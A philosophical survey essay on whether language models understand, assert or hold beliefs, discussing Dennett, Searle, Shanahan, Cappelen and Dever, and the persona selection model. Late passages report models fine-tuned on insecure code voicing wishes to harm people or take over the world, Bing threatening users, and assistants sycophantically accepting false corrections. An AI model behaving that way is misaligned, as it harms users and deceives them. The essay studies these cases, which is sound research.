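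These observations date from around 2023 and concern habits that developers can change. An assistant that ends its advice with a question about the soil has asked for clarification, and researchers can measure whether assistants ask when they need to. Birhane and McGann go too far when they say that a model's text has no reliable relationship to the real world. If that were true, nobody could count on an assistant to name the capital of Spain.

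### Algospeak

Their main example is algospeak, the vocabulary people invent to get past automatic filters on social media. Platforms often use keyword lists to find posts about death, sex or self-harm. Users who want to discuss these subjects write "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for "sex workers" and "leg booty" for "LGBT+". An invented word works only if other people can tell what it means, and they can because they know what the group talks about and why someone would need to disguise it.

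Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words in this way if a user prompted it to. They doubt it would do so unprompted to keep a conversation going, because nothing makes the conversation matter to it. They add that if conversations mattered to models at all, we would probably already see models steering them towards what they "want" to talk about.

The algospeak example combines a prediction, that a model won't invent words to get around a block, with a premise, that a model has nothing at stake. An experimenter could test the prediction by giving a model a task and blocking the words it needs. If the model invented others, Birhane and McGann could answer that the urgency still belonged to whoever set the task, so this was not algospeak in their sense. That answer would be consistent with their theory, but it would mean that inventing words had never been the real criterion.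 They would be relying on the premise, which the experiment wouldn't test.

### Patterns without experience

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs test GPT-3 with a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked people whether they had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3's answer described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. They argue that a model can write convincingly about experience without having any, because it can recombine the patterns people leave in what they write.

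Human speech also relies on patterns. Durt and colleagues write that a speaker often begins with only a vague idea of where her sentence is going, and familiar phrases help her find the rest. They compare the language she inherits to a glove that earlier speakers' hands have shaped. She wears the glove when she talks, but it moves with no hand inside when a model produces text. Their example is LaMDA, the system Lemoine thought was sentient, which printed that it had a deep fear of being shut down. They trace the reply to an old cliché about computers, best known from HAL 9000 in the film *2001*.

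This explains LaMDA's reply convincingly, but it is a weaker explanation of what models do in general. As with worked arithmetic, a network might have to learn something about a subject to reproduce the patterns in what people write about it. Durt and colleagues also admit that people often repeat clichés without thinking, and nobody concludes that these people understand nothing. Their argument shows that moving descriptions of experience are poor evidence of experience, but not that a machine could never have any. They also say that they aren't looking for something unique to humans.

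### Standing behind what one says

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, relies on a different premise, which he takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, anyone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims at once: that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she is sincere.

If the neighbour says, "You're drowning that plant, and I hate to see it," the woman can reply that the soil is dry, that it's none of his business, or that he has never cared about plants. He could answer by showing her the soil, reminding her that she asked for his opinion, or pointing to his own well-kept garden. For Monti, these answers depend respectively on relations to the natural world, to a social world shared with her, and to an inner life, and a model lacks all three. He therefore calls models linguistic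 machines, which produce the performances of a communicative agent without being one.

Monti adds that a communicative agent can step back from the norms she follows and change course after hearing reasons. If developers ban certain words, a chatbot can't use them, dispute the ban or revise the rule. But a call-centre worker who has to follow a script may not be able to revise it either, though she can see that the rule is foolish and complain about it. A model can also generate a complaint, so Monti has to explain why it isn't a real one. His reason is that the model has no world or inner life for the complaint to come from. This returns to his earlier argument, and he asserts that the model lacks inner states more than he argues for it.

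Monti grants that developers could narrow the gap. An assistant that showed which of its sources a statement came from would treat the user as someone owed an explanation. But he thinks the exchange still wouldn't be reciprocal, because the user could change her mind about what she values and the machine couldn't.

### Understanding until proven otherwise

When two people talk, each usually assumes the other understands until something goes wrong. Ferrario (2025), in *The bewitching AI*, uses this habit to explain why models seem to understand. Following Wittgenstein, she treats understanding as something people show in what they do together rather than a hidden state. On this view, communication requires speakers to keep the same reference points. If someone says early on that their basil is *not* in a pot, a partner who understands won't later recommend a bigger pot. Ferrario argues that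 models can't consistently keep track of negations and contradictions through a conversation. This failure doesn't show in stereotyped exchanges, so people keep assuming the model understands. She concludes that the illusion deepens as models get better at these exchanges.

Whether a model can keep track of a negation over a long conversation is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. Ferrario's conclusion that improvement makes a model a better illusion is harder to defend. If understanding consists in what speakers do in public, a model that learned to handle negations and contradictions as well as people do would have acquired some understanding. Calling it a better illusion would bring back the hidden state that Ferrario set aside. Her conclusion holds only while the improvement is confined to familiar situations. Within that limit it is a useful warning, because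 a user who has had a hundred routine conversations with an assistant has little evidence about how it will do in a strange one.

### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they think dismissing models as simple statistical machines hides how much these systems change the people who use them.

Their definition of an agent has three conditions:

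- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Sustaining itself makes some things good and others bad for it, so its norms are its own.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its behaviour, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings by those norms.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets the conditions of individuality, normativity and asymmetry. It builds its own parts from what it absorbs, it needs sugar to survive, so sugar is good for it, and it does the swimming. A language model depends on people's work to exist, and its training measures error by a standard its developers chose. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore hold that it fails the conditions of individuality and normativity. It partly meets the condition of asymmetry, since its output becomes part of its next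 input, and tools and stored notes increase its influence on what happens next.

They call such a system an interlocutor automaton. It operates without human help and can carry one side of a conversation, but it has no purposes of its own. Human purposes still organise its text, because it learned from the words of people who were trying to explain, persuade or console. They also call it a "library-that-talks". The user supplies what it lacks by treating it as a conversational partner, somewhat as people imagine the replies of an absent friend.

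An automaton like this can also affect how the user thinks. Suppose the woman is writing a note to her neighbour, and software that has adapted to her style keeps suggesting how to end her sentences. She accepts a suggestion because it is what she was about to say, or seems to be. Unlike a notebook, which holds what she has already thought, the software offers suggestions while she is still forming the thought, and she takes the result as hers although she didn't write all of it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this midtended agency. If they are right, a system can affect what people mean without meaning anything itself.

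Their definition covers agency, not speaking. A bacterium is an agent by their definition but can't promise anyone anything, and a company can sign a contract without having a metabolism. So a model that fails their conditions isn't an autonomous agent in their sense, but showing that it can't tell anybody anything takes a further argument. They also accept that models count as agents quite easily on another common view, which defines minds by how they process information.

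### The reply from human cases

Cappelen and Dever's earlier book explained how a system's words could refer to things. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they defend the claim that models have full mental lives, and they call the dispute with their critics a Game of Lacks. A critic says that models lack something that thought or speech requires, and Cappelen and Dever reply either that it isn't required or that models have it.

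To show that a feature is unnecessary for speech, they look for people who speak without it. Some people can't walk or touch things, some avoid company, and some cling to their opinions whatever the evidence, but all of them can talk. Any condition on speech has to count these people as speakers. This rules out the cruder claims that speakers need a human-like body. It also counts against requiring speakers to share a single way of life, since people in different times and places have lived very differently.

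To show that a language model has some feature, Cappelen and Dever look for an unfamiliar form of it. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has objected that a system can't have beliefs about our world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from it. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had picked a marble at random. It put the chance of red at 99.9%. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered the chance to zero. They answer the complaint that the model had met only text about marbles by saying that being told something is one way to learn about the world. Durt and colleagues compare the model to an empty glove, whereas Cappelen and Dever say that a model which reaches the world through language is "wearing gloves to get a better grip".

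They have a bolder way of showing that a feature is present. Suppose detectives have a good case that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the case is good enough, the detectives should conclude that he does have one. Likewise, if Claude plainly answers questions and answering requires understanding, then Claude understands. This reasoning is valid, but critics doubt that a model answers questions in the sense that requires understanding. Pointing to its replies won't settle that, since ELIZA's users would also have said that the program plainly answered them.

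The comparison with other people also works less well against precarity. Everyone who has ever spoken had a living body that could be hurt, so no human case can show that speech is possible without one. Cappelen and Dever mention extending the comparison to aliens, ghosts and gods, but leave open how far to take it. The extension may be worth making, because most people believe their gods can think without a body, and many believe that a god who can't be harmed has made promises. They may be mistaken, but they don't seem to be misusing the word "promise". A defender of precarity could reply that they are picturing a god as a person. Even so, the example gives some reason to doubt that vulnerability is part of what the word means.

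### Following norms without owning them

A more modest reply is that models take part in conversation even though they have no norms of their own. An assistant usually keeps to the subject, corrects a mistake when a user points it out, and changes its tone when she asks. Monti accepts that models adapt to what users tell them, at least to some degree. Barandiaran and Almendros say that training keeps the output within bounds that people recognise as acceptable, and that models can often find errors in their earlier output if someone asks them to. On this view, a model is sensitive to the norms of conversation in much the same way as a small child who says "thank you" before she can explain or question the custom.

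The comparison with the child supports the reply only in part. She is coming to hold the norm as her own, and adults treat her mistakes as hers while she learns. A thermostat also responds to a standard that somebody else set, but it takes no part in arguing about what that standard should be. A model does more than a thermostat because it responds to reasons stated in words, across many subjects, so it is reasonable to call its replies relevant, rude or inconsistent. But a rude reply doesn't show that the model has done wrong, because the norm would then have to bind the model as well as describe its output.

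### What memory, sensors or a robot body could supply

Engineering could do more to meet some of the critics' conditions than others. The table's judgements about added equipment are partly inferences from what the critics say about the models they knew.

| Condition | Could memory, sensors, a robot body or long tool use supply it? | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification and repairing misunderstandings (Birhane and McGann) | Yes, in outward behaviour, through training and memory | Empirical |
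| Keeping hold of reference points (Ferrario) | Probably, through memory and better models | Empirical |
| Sensing and acting on physical surroundings (Birhane and McGann) | Yes, through sensors and a robot body | Empirical |
| Being the source of one's behaviour (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Partly, through memory and long tool use | Partly empirical, but full agency also requires norms of one's own |
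| Questioning norms and revising them (Monti) | Partly, if developers let a system change its own rules | Empirical about behaviour, philosophical about whether it is reflection |
| Belonging to a community (Birhane and McGann, Monti) | Partly, through long contact with the same people | Depends on how those people treat the system |
| Having experiences (Durt and colleagues) | Unknown, since more equipment need not bring experience | Factual, but with no agreed test |
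| Sustaining oneself and having something to lose (Barandiaran and Almendros, Birhane and McGann) | Not by any of these alone | Largely a matter of definition |

Memory is the easiest to add to a model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can still speak although he can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They describe software that does much the same job as those notes and photographs by storing and reorganising summaries of earlier text.

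Sensors alone do not let a model explore its surroundings as an animal does. A model that accepts photographs can describe a wilting plant, but Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it is analysing a picture somebody gave it. An animal moves its head or steps closer, sees something new, and moves again. A robot could do this too. Barandiaran and Almendros expected robot bodies to make a significant difference to what models can do, but thought it too early to judge how well such robots would work.

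A robot that had looked after the woman's garden for a year might feel the soil, remember that last summer's basil drowned, ask her which plants she cares about most, and return to its charger when its battery runs low. It would meet most of the requirements in the upper half of the table. Barandiaran and Almendros would still deny that it was an autonomous agent if a technician replaced its worn parts and its designers had decided that it should stay charged. They think systems built like today's models might never meet the requirement for a living body, although they can imagine designs that would come closer. Birhane and McGann also allow that engineers might one day build an artificial speaker, but say that fluent text could never be the evidence for it.

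If a condition on speaking holds by definition, no experiment can show that a talking robot meets it, so its defenders need to explain why speaking should be defined that way. For promises, one reason to require something at stake is obvious, because people have less reason to rely on someone who loses nothing by breaking his word. But a man who has promised to water his neighbour's basil, and who is emigrating on Saturday and will never see her again, may lose nothing if he lets it die on Friday. He still owes her the watering. She can hold him to his promise because he belongs to a community whose members answer to one another, even when he no longer has anything to fear from them. A year of reliable watering wouldn't by itself give a robot that standing, because other people would have to treat its promises as its own and have some good reason to do so.

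## The intentional stance, role play and literal ascription

A user asks an assistant who wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, a 1982 philosophy book, and it names John McDowell. When she objects that Gareth Evans wrote it, the assistant replies, "You're right, and I'm sorry for the mistake. It was Gareth Evans." Cappelen and Dever mention this kind of correction as something anyone can observe an assistant doing. The user needs some way to describe what the assistant did, whether or not it could owe her an apology. Theorists have defended several ways of doing so.

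### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is to work it out from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. The second is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. The third is to take the intentional stance, which Dennett defines as interpreting a thing's behaviour "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). Someone playing a chess program can't calculate its next move from its code, but if she assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, she can expect it to take a queen she has left undefended.

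To take this stance towards the assistant, the user supposes that it believed McDowell wrote the book, wants to be accurate and trusts her on the point. She can then predict the correction. She can also predict that if she asks for a bibliography later in the conversation, it will list the book under Evans. Nobody could make that prediction by inspecting the network's weights one at a time.

Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of a thing's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it does.

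John Searle, another American philosopher, objected that some ascriptions of mental states are only "as if". A person who says she is thirsty reports a state she is in. If she says her lawn is thirsty, to use Searle's example, she means that it needs water, and she knows that it doesn't feel anything. He argued that if such talk were enough to give something a mind, everything would have one, because we can describe even water running downhill as trying to find the easiest way to the bottom. On his view, the assistant at most behaves as if it had believed one thing and now believes another.

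To answer the charge that everything would have a mind, Dennett imagined crediting a lectern with a wish to stay where it is. Taking the stance towards the lectern gains us nothing, because we already expected it to stay put. Taking it towards the assistant improves our predictions a good deal. But Searle can reply that a description's usefulness for prediction doesn't show that the assistant has the state it names. Dennett and Searle disagree about what a belief is, and more information about the apology wouldn't settle that.

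The stance is also weak in practice, because anyone who chooses the beliefs and desires afterwards can explain whatever happens. If the assistant had stuck to McDowell, the user could have said it was sure of itself, and if it had apologised for a correct answer, she could have said it wanted to please her. She tests the stance only when she commits to the beliefs and desires beforehand.

### When shorthand stops being harmless

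Shanahan accepts the intentional stance for everyday devices. People say that a phone thinks they are in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody takes it seriously enough to tell a mail server to try harder. But telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on reasoning tasks. When such encouragement works, users find it harder to remember that words like "thinks" are shorthand.

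Shanahan compares two conversations. In the first, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. In the second, she asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system that uses a language model, and gets the same answer. She might casually say that both knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could look at a map. BOT's software has put her question into a script about a clever AI that answers questions, and the model has continued the script. Shanahan says that even under the intentional stance we can't meaningfully credit BOT with knowing that there is a person at the other end of the conversation. If so, an assistant like BOT can't believe it has misled anybody, and when it apologises, it isn't aware of anyone it is apologising to.

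Shanahan also argues that the model inside BOT doesn't know the fact about Burundi. It might know that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is different knowledge. Someone can likewise know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing anything about stars. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that a network learns only which words follow which. He does make the stronger claim that the model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. Researchers can test that claim, because it is about how networks work.

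In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects many readers' interpretation of his earlier paper, that chatbots are just next-token predictors and could never have beliefs, and regrets some of the sentences that invited it. When he says that a model doesn't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" isn't always the right word for it, even where it would be the right word for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word was originally used in situations such as one person asking whether a pot is full and another going over, looking inside and reporting back. A program that can only chat can't do this. The word needs fewer caveats as engineers add image input, web search, code execution and eventually a body.

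By this standard, it matters how the assistant changed its answer. If it had only the conversation to rely on, it took the user's word. If it withdrew its answer after searching a library catalogue and finding Evans's name, it did something much more like looking into the pot. Many assistants can now run such searches, so Shanahan's reasons for caution in 2022 apply less strongly to them, as his own later account implies.

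The risk here is being too conservative. The original use of a word doesn't fix its correct use forever. For example, people still say that diesel ships sail, without needing a caveat.

### Playing the part of an assistant

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest applying verbs such as "believes", "regrets" and "apologises" to a character the model plays, rather than to the model itself. Before a conversation starts, software gives the model a text that describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, often with sample dialogue. The model then produces what someone who fitted that description would probably say. When a user catches a mistake, a helpful assistant apologises and corrects it. With a different opening text, the same model might have played a pompous scholar who insisted that the original answer was right.

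This way of talking was useful in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing assistant threatened some users and told another that it loved him. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model had learned from a vast number of novels and screenplays, in which rejected lovers and rogue AIs are stock characters, and that the conversations had steered it into those roles. They disagree with people who thought the machine had revealed its true self, because they deny that there is any authentic voice underneath.

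Shanahan and colleagues also compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied one role in advance. They suggest thinking of it as keeping many possible characters open at once, with each new line ruling some of them out. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions and finally gives up. The model then names an object that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. They acknowledge that an assistant that wrote its choice in hidden notes would name the same object each time.

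The user could try something similar with the apology by asking the assistant why it named McDowell. Suppose the first answer is that it was thinking of the book's editor, but when she regenerates the reply, the new answer is that it confused the book with McDowell's own *Mind and World*. She should then doubt that either answer reports what caused the mistake. People also explain their own answers wrongly, as many readers of the report on crime in Addison may have done, but a person asked twice in a minute would usually give the same explanation.

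Cappelen and Dever object that role play requires more of a mind than answering a question does. Someone playing a question-answerer needs a plan to play that character and beliefs about what it would say. If we have to credit a model with mental states either way, they would rather credit it with the ones it appears to have. This is a good objection to the view that models literally play roles, but Shanahan and colleagues offer role play as a metaphor, and they deny that the underlying system has beliefs or goals of its own, even simulated ones. A metaphor can't explain how the model stays in character, though. That explanation has to come from the model's training, and researchers have since proposed a testable one, the persona selection model.

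Describing a system as role-playing could also make its actions seem less serious than they are. If an assistant playing a careless clerk cancels a customer's order, the order is really cancelled. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a system can send emails, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who acts for itself begins to look "a little moot".

### The Hog Argument

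Cappelen and Dever think that we should take the ordinary descriptions literally. They call their conclusion the Whole Hog Thesis, and their argument for it has two premises. One is a set of simple observations about what assistants do. The other is that mental capacities come connected, so that evidence for one is evidence for others. For the exchange about Evans, the argument goes like this:

1. The assistant understood the user's correction and answered her.
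2. Anything that understands an English sentence knows what its words mean and how they combine.
3. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
5. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.
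6. So the assistant is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which can make assertions, know things, want things and carry out plans.

Cappelen and Dever don't claim that these connections hold by definition. If someone can name the director of one French film after another, you conclude that she knows about French cinema, although she could conceivably be guessing. They think the same inference is reasonable for an assistant, and that anyone who accepts step 1 but denies that the assistant knows anything has to explain why its answers keep turning out right.

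They leave consciousness out of the book. They mention that emotions could be added to the list but don't argue for adding them. Their argument would therefore show, at most, that the assistant believed it had made a mistake and intended to correct it, not that it was sorry.

Most critics reject the first step. Some object that a model is "just autocomplete", and Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody would infer from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" that he is just a basketball player. This "Just an X" fallacy is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A more careful critic adds the premise that predicting text fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply with a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that the system understands them. If it doesn't, he has assumed that there is no understanding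 to explain. But the critic can avoid this dilemma by describing what needs explaining in neutral terms, as the fact that certain words appear after others, and then asking whether the best explanation mentions understanding.

Critics make a similar complaint about the Hog Argument, which seems to start from the disputed assumption that the assistant understood the correction. Cappelen and Dever answer that inquiry normally starts this way. A biologist studies frogs without waiting for a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have Mandarin speakers talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about what a language is.

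Cappelen and Dever also defend people's ability to tell things that have minds from things that don't. They think people are extremely good at this, and would put the success rate well above 99%. Hardly anyone, for example, believes that a refrigerator has opinions. ELIZA is the obvious counterexample, and in reply they cite a company vice-president who mistook the program for a person but was typing "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. They grant that some evidence, such as a sighting of the Loch Ness monster, is too close to the conclusion to persuade a doubter. But they think that almost everybody without a theory to defend sees assistants as answering questions, and that no starting point would satisfy every sceptic.

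The success rate is the weak part of this defence. People built up their record on other people, dogs and refrigerators, which are easy cases. A cashier who has never mistaken a leaf for a banknote may still accept a good forgery. Cappelen and Dever point out that the mere possibility of a mistake is no reason to suspect one, but with language models there is a particular reason. Developers train them on what people write, so their replies would tend to resemble those of someone who understands, whether or not the models understand anything. The ordinary observation still counts as evidence, and a critic who dismisses it has to explain the assistant's success, but it can't support the whole argument alone.

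### Do users mean it?

The critic might suggest that users only half mean what they say. Cappelen and Dever test this by imagining that someone challenges the speaker. If you say that your refrigerator is angry with you and a friend asks whether refrigerators get angry, you admit you only meant that the ice machine is broken. If you say that ChatGPT told you how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend asks whether it really tells people things, you will probably say yes and describe the directions. They add that "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude" sounds natural, which would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for Claude.

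They also consider the philosopher Fintan Mallory's suggestion that users are playing a game of make-believe, as children do when they use leaves for teacups. If a stick breaks while children are using it as a sword, they can decide whether the sword has broken too. Someone who reads "It was Gareth Evans" in an assistant's reply can't decide what the assistant has told her. Children also tire of a game and stop, while people go on treating assistants as having answered.

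These are good reasons to think that most users are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. But Cappelen and Dever invented the sample dialogues, and the result may depend on the verb. A user who says that the assistant corrected itself would probably stand by that claim. If she said that it felt bad about the mistake, and a friend asked whether it really did, she might well take it back. Users may also be wrong about the claims they stand by.

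### What debunking can show

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the arguments against crediting models with minds. They call people who accept at least some such ascriptions inflationists, and people who reject them all deflationists. They say deflationists commonly rely on two strategies.

One way to test whether an assistant understood a correction is to look for failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she memorised the answers. Similarly, if a user tells an assistant that its correct answer is wrong, and the assistant apologises and switches to a false one, it is less likely to have understood the earlier correction.

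Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning if a missing ability is the best explanation of the failure, but often it isn't. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words as tokens, not letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have characteristic failures too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. An assistant that gives in to a user's false correction might likewise know the right answer, if its training had made agreeing a stronger habit than stating the facts.

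The other strategy is to explain the behaviour by its causes. The deflationist says that the assistant prints apologies because it learned from a lot of text in which people apologise, so we don't need to suppose that it recognised a mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues say this strategy works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation without mental states is the better one.

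Mechanistic and mental explanations often don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain someone's apology in terms of nerve cells, and the person may still have noticed his mistake. Training a network to predict text also doesn't rule out reasoning, since the network might get better at predicting arguments by learning to reason, just as it might get better at predicting worked arithmetic by learning to calculate.

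Where the two explanations compete, deflationists usually defend theirs as simpler because it needs fewer entities, but simplicity decides the matter only when the explanations are otherwise equally good. "It was predicting the next token" fits any reply the assistant could have given. The hypothesis that it can recognise mistakes is more informative, because we can use it to predict how well the assistant will handle other corrections, and it could turn out to be false.

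Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the causal strategy plausibly works for models' descriptions of feelings, much as Durt and colleagues used it on LaMDA's stated fear of being shut down. By their reasoning, the "I'm sorry" in the apology gives us little reason to believe the model feels regret, because the training text explains the phrase, but "It was Gareth Evans" could still express a belief. They recommend a modest inflationism, on which everyday practice gives us some reason to credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, though other evidence could outweigh it. They advise more caution about consciousness.

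This view is easier to defend than the Whole Hog Thesis because it lets us accept some ascriptions and reject others. But it assumes that having a belief requires fairly little. Shanahan's account requires more, and Searle would not count something as a belief if we ascribe it only because doing so is useful.

### Abilities that don't work the human way

Someone determined not to anthropomorphise can make the opposite mistake. Millière and Rathkopf (*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, 2024) define anthropocentric bias as holding models to human standards without good reason and refusing to recognise an ability that differs from ours. They describe two forms.

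Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability. One team found that people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, noticed that the people had received instructions and practice with feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

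Mechanistic chauvinism means granting that a model performs a task well but denying that it has the ability to do it, because the model works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A network that has stored a huge table of sums can't add, since it fails on any sum outside the table, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no human uses that method.

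One might reply that human thought is the only clear example we have, so we have to measure models against it. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research must start from human abilities, but they say these should guide the search, not serve as a list of requirements. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they agree with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views of language have anthropomorphising assumptions built in.

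So whether the assistant can correct its errors depends on whether it can tell good corrections from bad ones on many subjects. It works everything out afresh from the text of the conversation, where a person would remember, but that doesn't rule out its correcting them. The argument may not extend to apologising. A sum is right or wrong however someone arrives at it, but much of what people want from an apology is for the other person to mind what they did. Austin would have said that an insincere apology is still an apology, though an abuse of the practice. Someone who thinks that only a speaker capable of minding can apologise is taking a view about what apologies are, and need not be biased against machines.

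### Communication without a mind in the sender

All the descriptions so far concern what goes on in the assistant or in the character it plays. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann offered a theory of communication that doesn't depend on what goes on in the sender's mind. Fenoglio (2026) explains in *Asymmetric Communication* that, for Luhmann, communication combines information, an utterance and an act of understanding, and the receiver completes it. The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito extends this to algorithms, which she thinks can take part in communication without understanding anything. She calls the result artificial communication. On this view, if the user reads "It was Gareth Evans", takes it as a correction and changes her footnote, communication has taken place.

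Fenoglio accepts this but objects that Luhmann's theory explains how a message gets through, not why some messages count as correct or justified. To explain that, Fenoglio draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. In an exchange with a language model, only the human keeps score. People decide whether an output is correct and what standing it has, and they are accountable for it. The assistant therefore doesn't commit itself to anything by saying "I'm sorry". If the user publishes the wrong name, she has to answer for it, perhaps along with the company that supplied the assistant.

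This account explains well how someone can learn from a text that has no speaker, and it discourages companies from blaming their software. But its claim that only the receiver enforces correctness is hard to reconcile with some exchanges. If the user had been wrong instead, and the assistant had refused to change its answer and linked to the library's catalogue, it would seem to have held her to a standard. Fenoglio could reply that the refusal has an effect only because people take notice of it and trust catalogues. But a librarian's correction also has no effect if everyone ignores it. The difference must be that ignoring the librarian can wrong her, because she has a standing among other people that the assistant lacks.

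Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a system has this standing, because it is a position people confer, not a skill. Greater capability wouldn't give a model this standing, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could grant it to some models. This may be right about responsibility, but it also means that a user can't use the theory to decide whether to believe the assistant's next answer.

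### Two further questions for the assistant

The user could find out more about the apology in two ways. She could claim, in the same conversation, that the philosopher Peter Strawson wrote the book after all. Or she could repeat her original question word for word in a new conversation, where the assistant has no record of the first. The theorists don't discuss these cases, so the table gives what their descriptions seem to imply.

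| Description | She falsely insists on Strawson | She asks again in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | It keeps to Evans if it wants to be accurate, and gives way if it wants to please | It says Evans, unless we add that it forgets |
| Role play | It does what its character so far would do | It starts the part afresh, so McDowell is as likely as before |
| Hog Argument | It usually keeps to Evans, because it knows the answer | It says Evans, unless it has lost that knowledge |
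| Asymmetric communication | No prediction | No prediction |

Knowing how the system works is enough to predict what it will do in the new conversation. Chatting with a model doesn't change its weights, so without stored notes it starts again with the same probabilities and may well name McDowell. A user who thought it had learned from its mistake would be surprised. We can usually expect a person who admits an error to remember it tomorrow, and the main danger of literal ascription is that users carry this expectation over to a system for which it fails. Cappelen and Dever can accommodate the result by calling the assistant a forgetful believer, but they would have to learn that it forgets from engineers or by trying it.

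The false claim about Strawson is a better test, because we can't predict the outcome just from knowing in general how the model works. If the assistant apologises for right answers as readily as for wrong ones, the user has no reason to think it realised anything when it apologises. But if it accepts good corrections and resists bad ones across many subjects, she has a reason to say that it knows who wrote the book.

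## What experiments on the models show

The user who tested the assistant with a false claim about Strawson could see only its replies. Researchers with access to a network can also record the numbers it computes while producing a reply, change some of them, and see whether the reply changes. If a word such as "desperate" refers to something inside the network, changing that thing should affect the output in ways that fit the word's meaning.

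Three of the main 2026 publications on this question come from Anthropic and mostly concern Claude, which Anthropic sells, so the company has an interest in how human the model seems. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but they can try the methods on models whose weights are public.

### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues offered role play as a way of talking about language models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a similar idea, which they don't claim as their own, into a theory that makes predictions. According to the theory, a network learns during pretraining to simulate the people and characters in its data, because predicting what someone will say next often requires modelling what they believe and want. Post-training then refines one character, the assistant persona,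 whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves.

According to the theory, we can predict what a network will learn from a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. One team trained models to write code with security holes in reply to simple programming requests. The models also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the code mentioned either. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that somebody who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. When researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the same training no longer had this wider effect.

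Marks and colleagues compare such training to updating on evidence. In the usual notation, the odds that the persona is malicious change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(insecure code | malicious) / P(insecure code | helpful)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a programmer being malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer would write insecure code unasked half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. A single example of unrequested insecure code multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%. If the prompt asks for insecure code, both programmers would probably write it, so an example hardly changes the odds. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training does nothing but update in this way, since some of what networks learn in post-training appears to be new.

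They also cite behaviour that developers probably didn't train on purpose. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A network that builds its assistant out of human characters could easily produce such sentences.

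Their third kind of evidence comes from inside networks. A team studied GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after training had caused this kind of wider misbehaviour, and found an internal feature that could increase or suppress it. The same feature was active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. The theory predicts this if training moved the persona towards characters the network could already simulate. The evidence is stronger because the model isn't Anthropic's.

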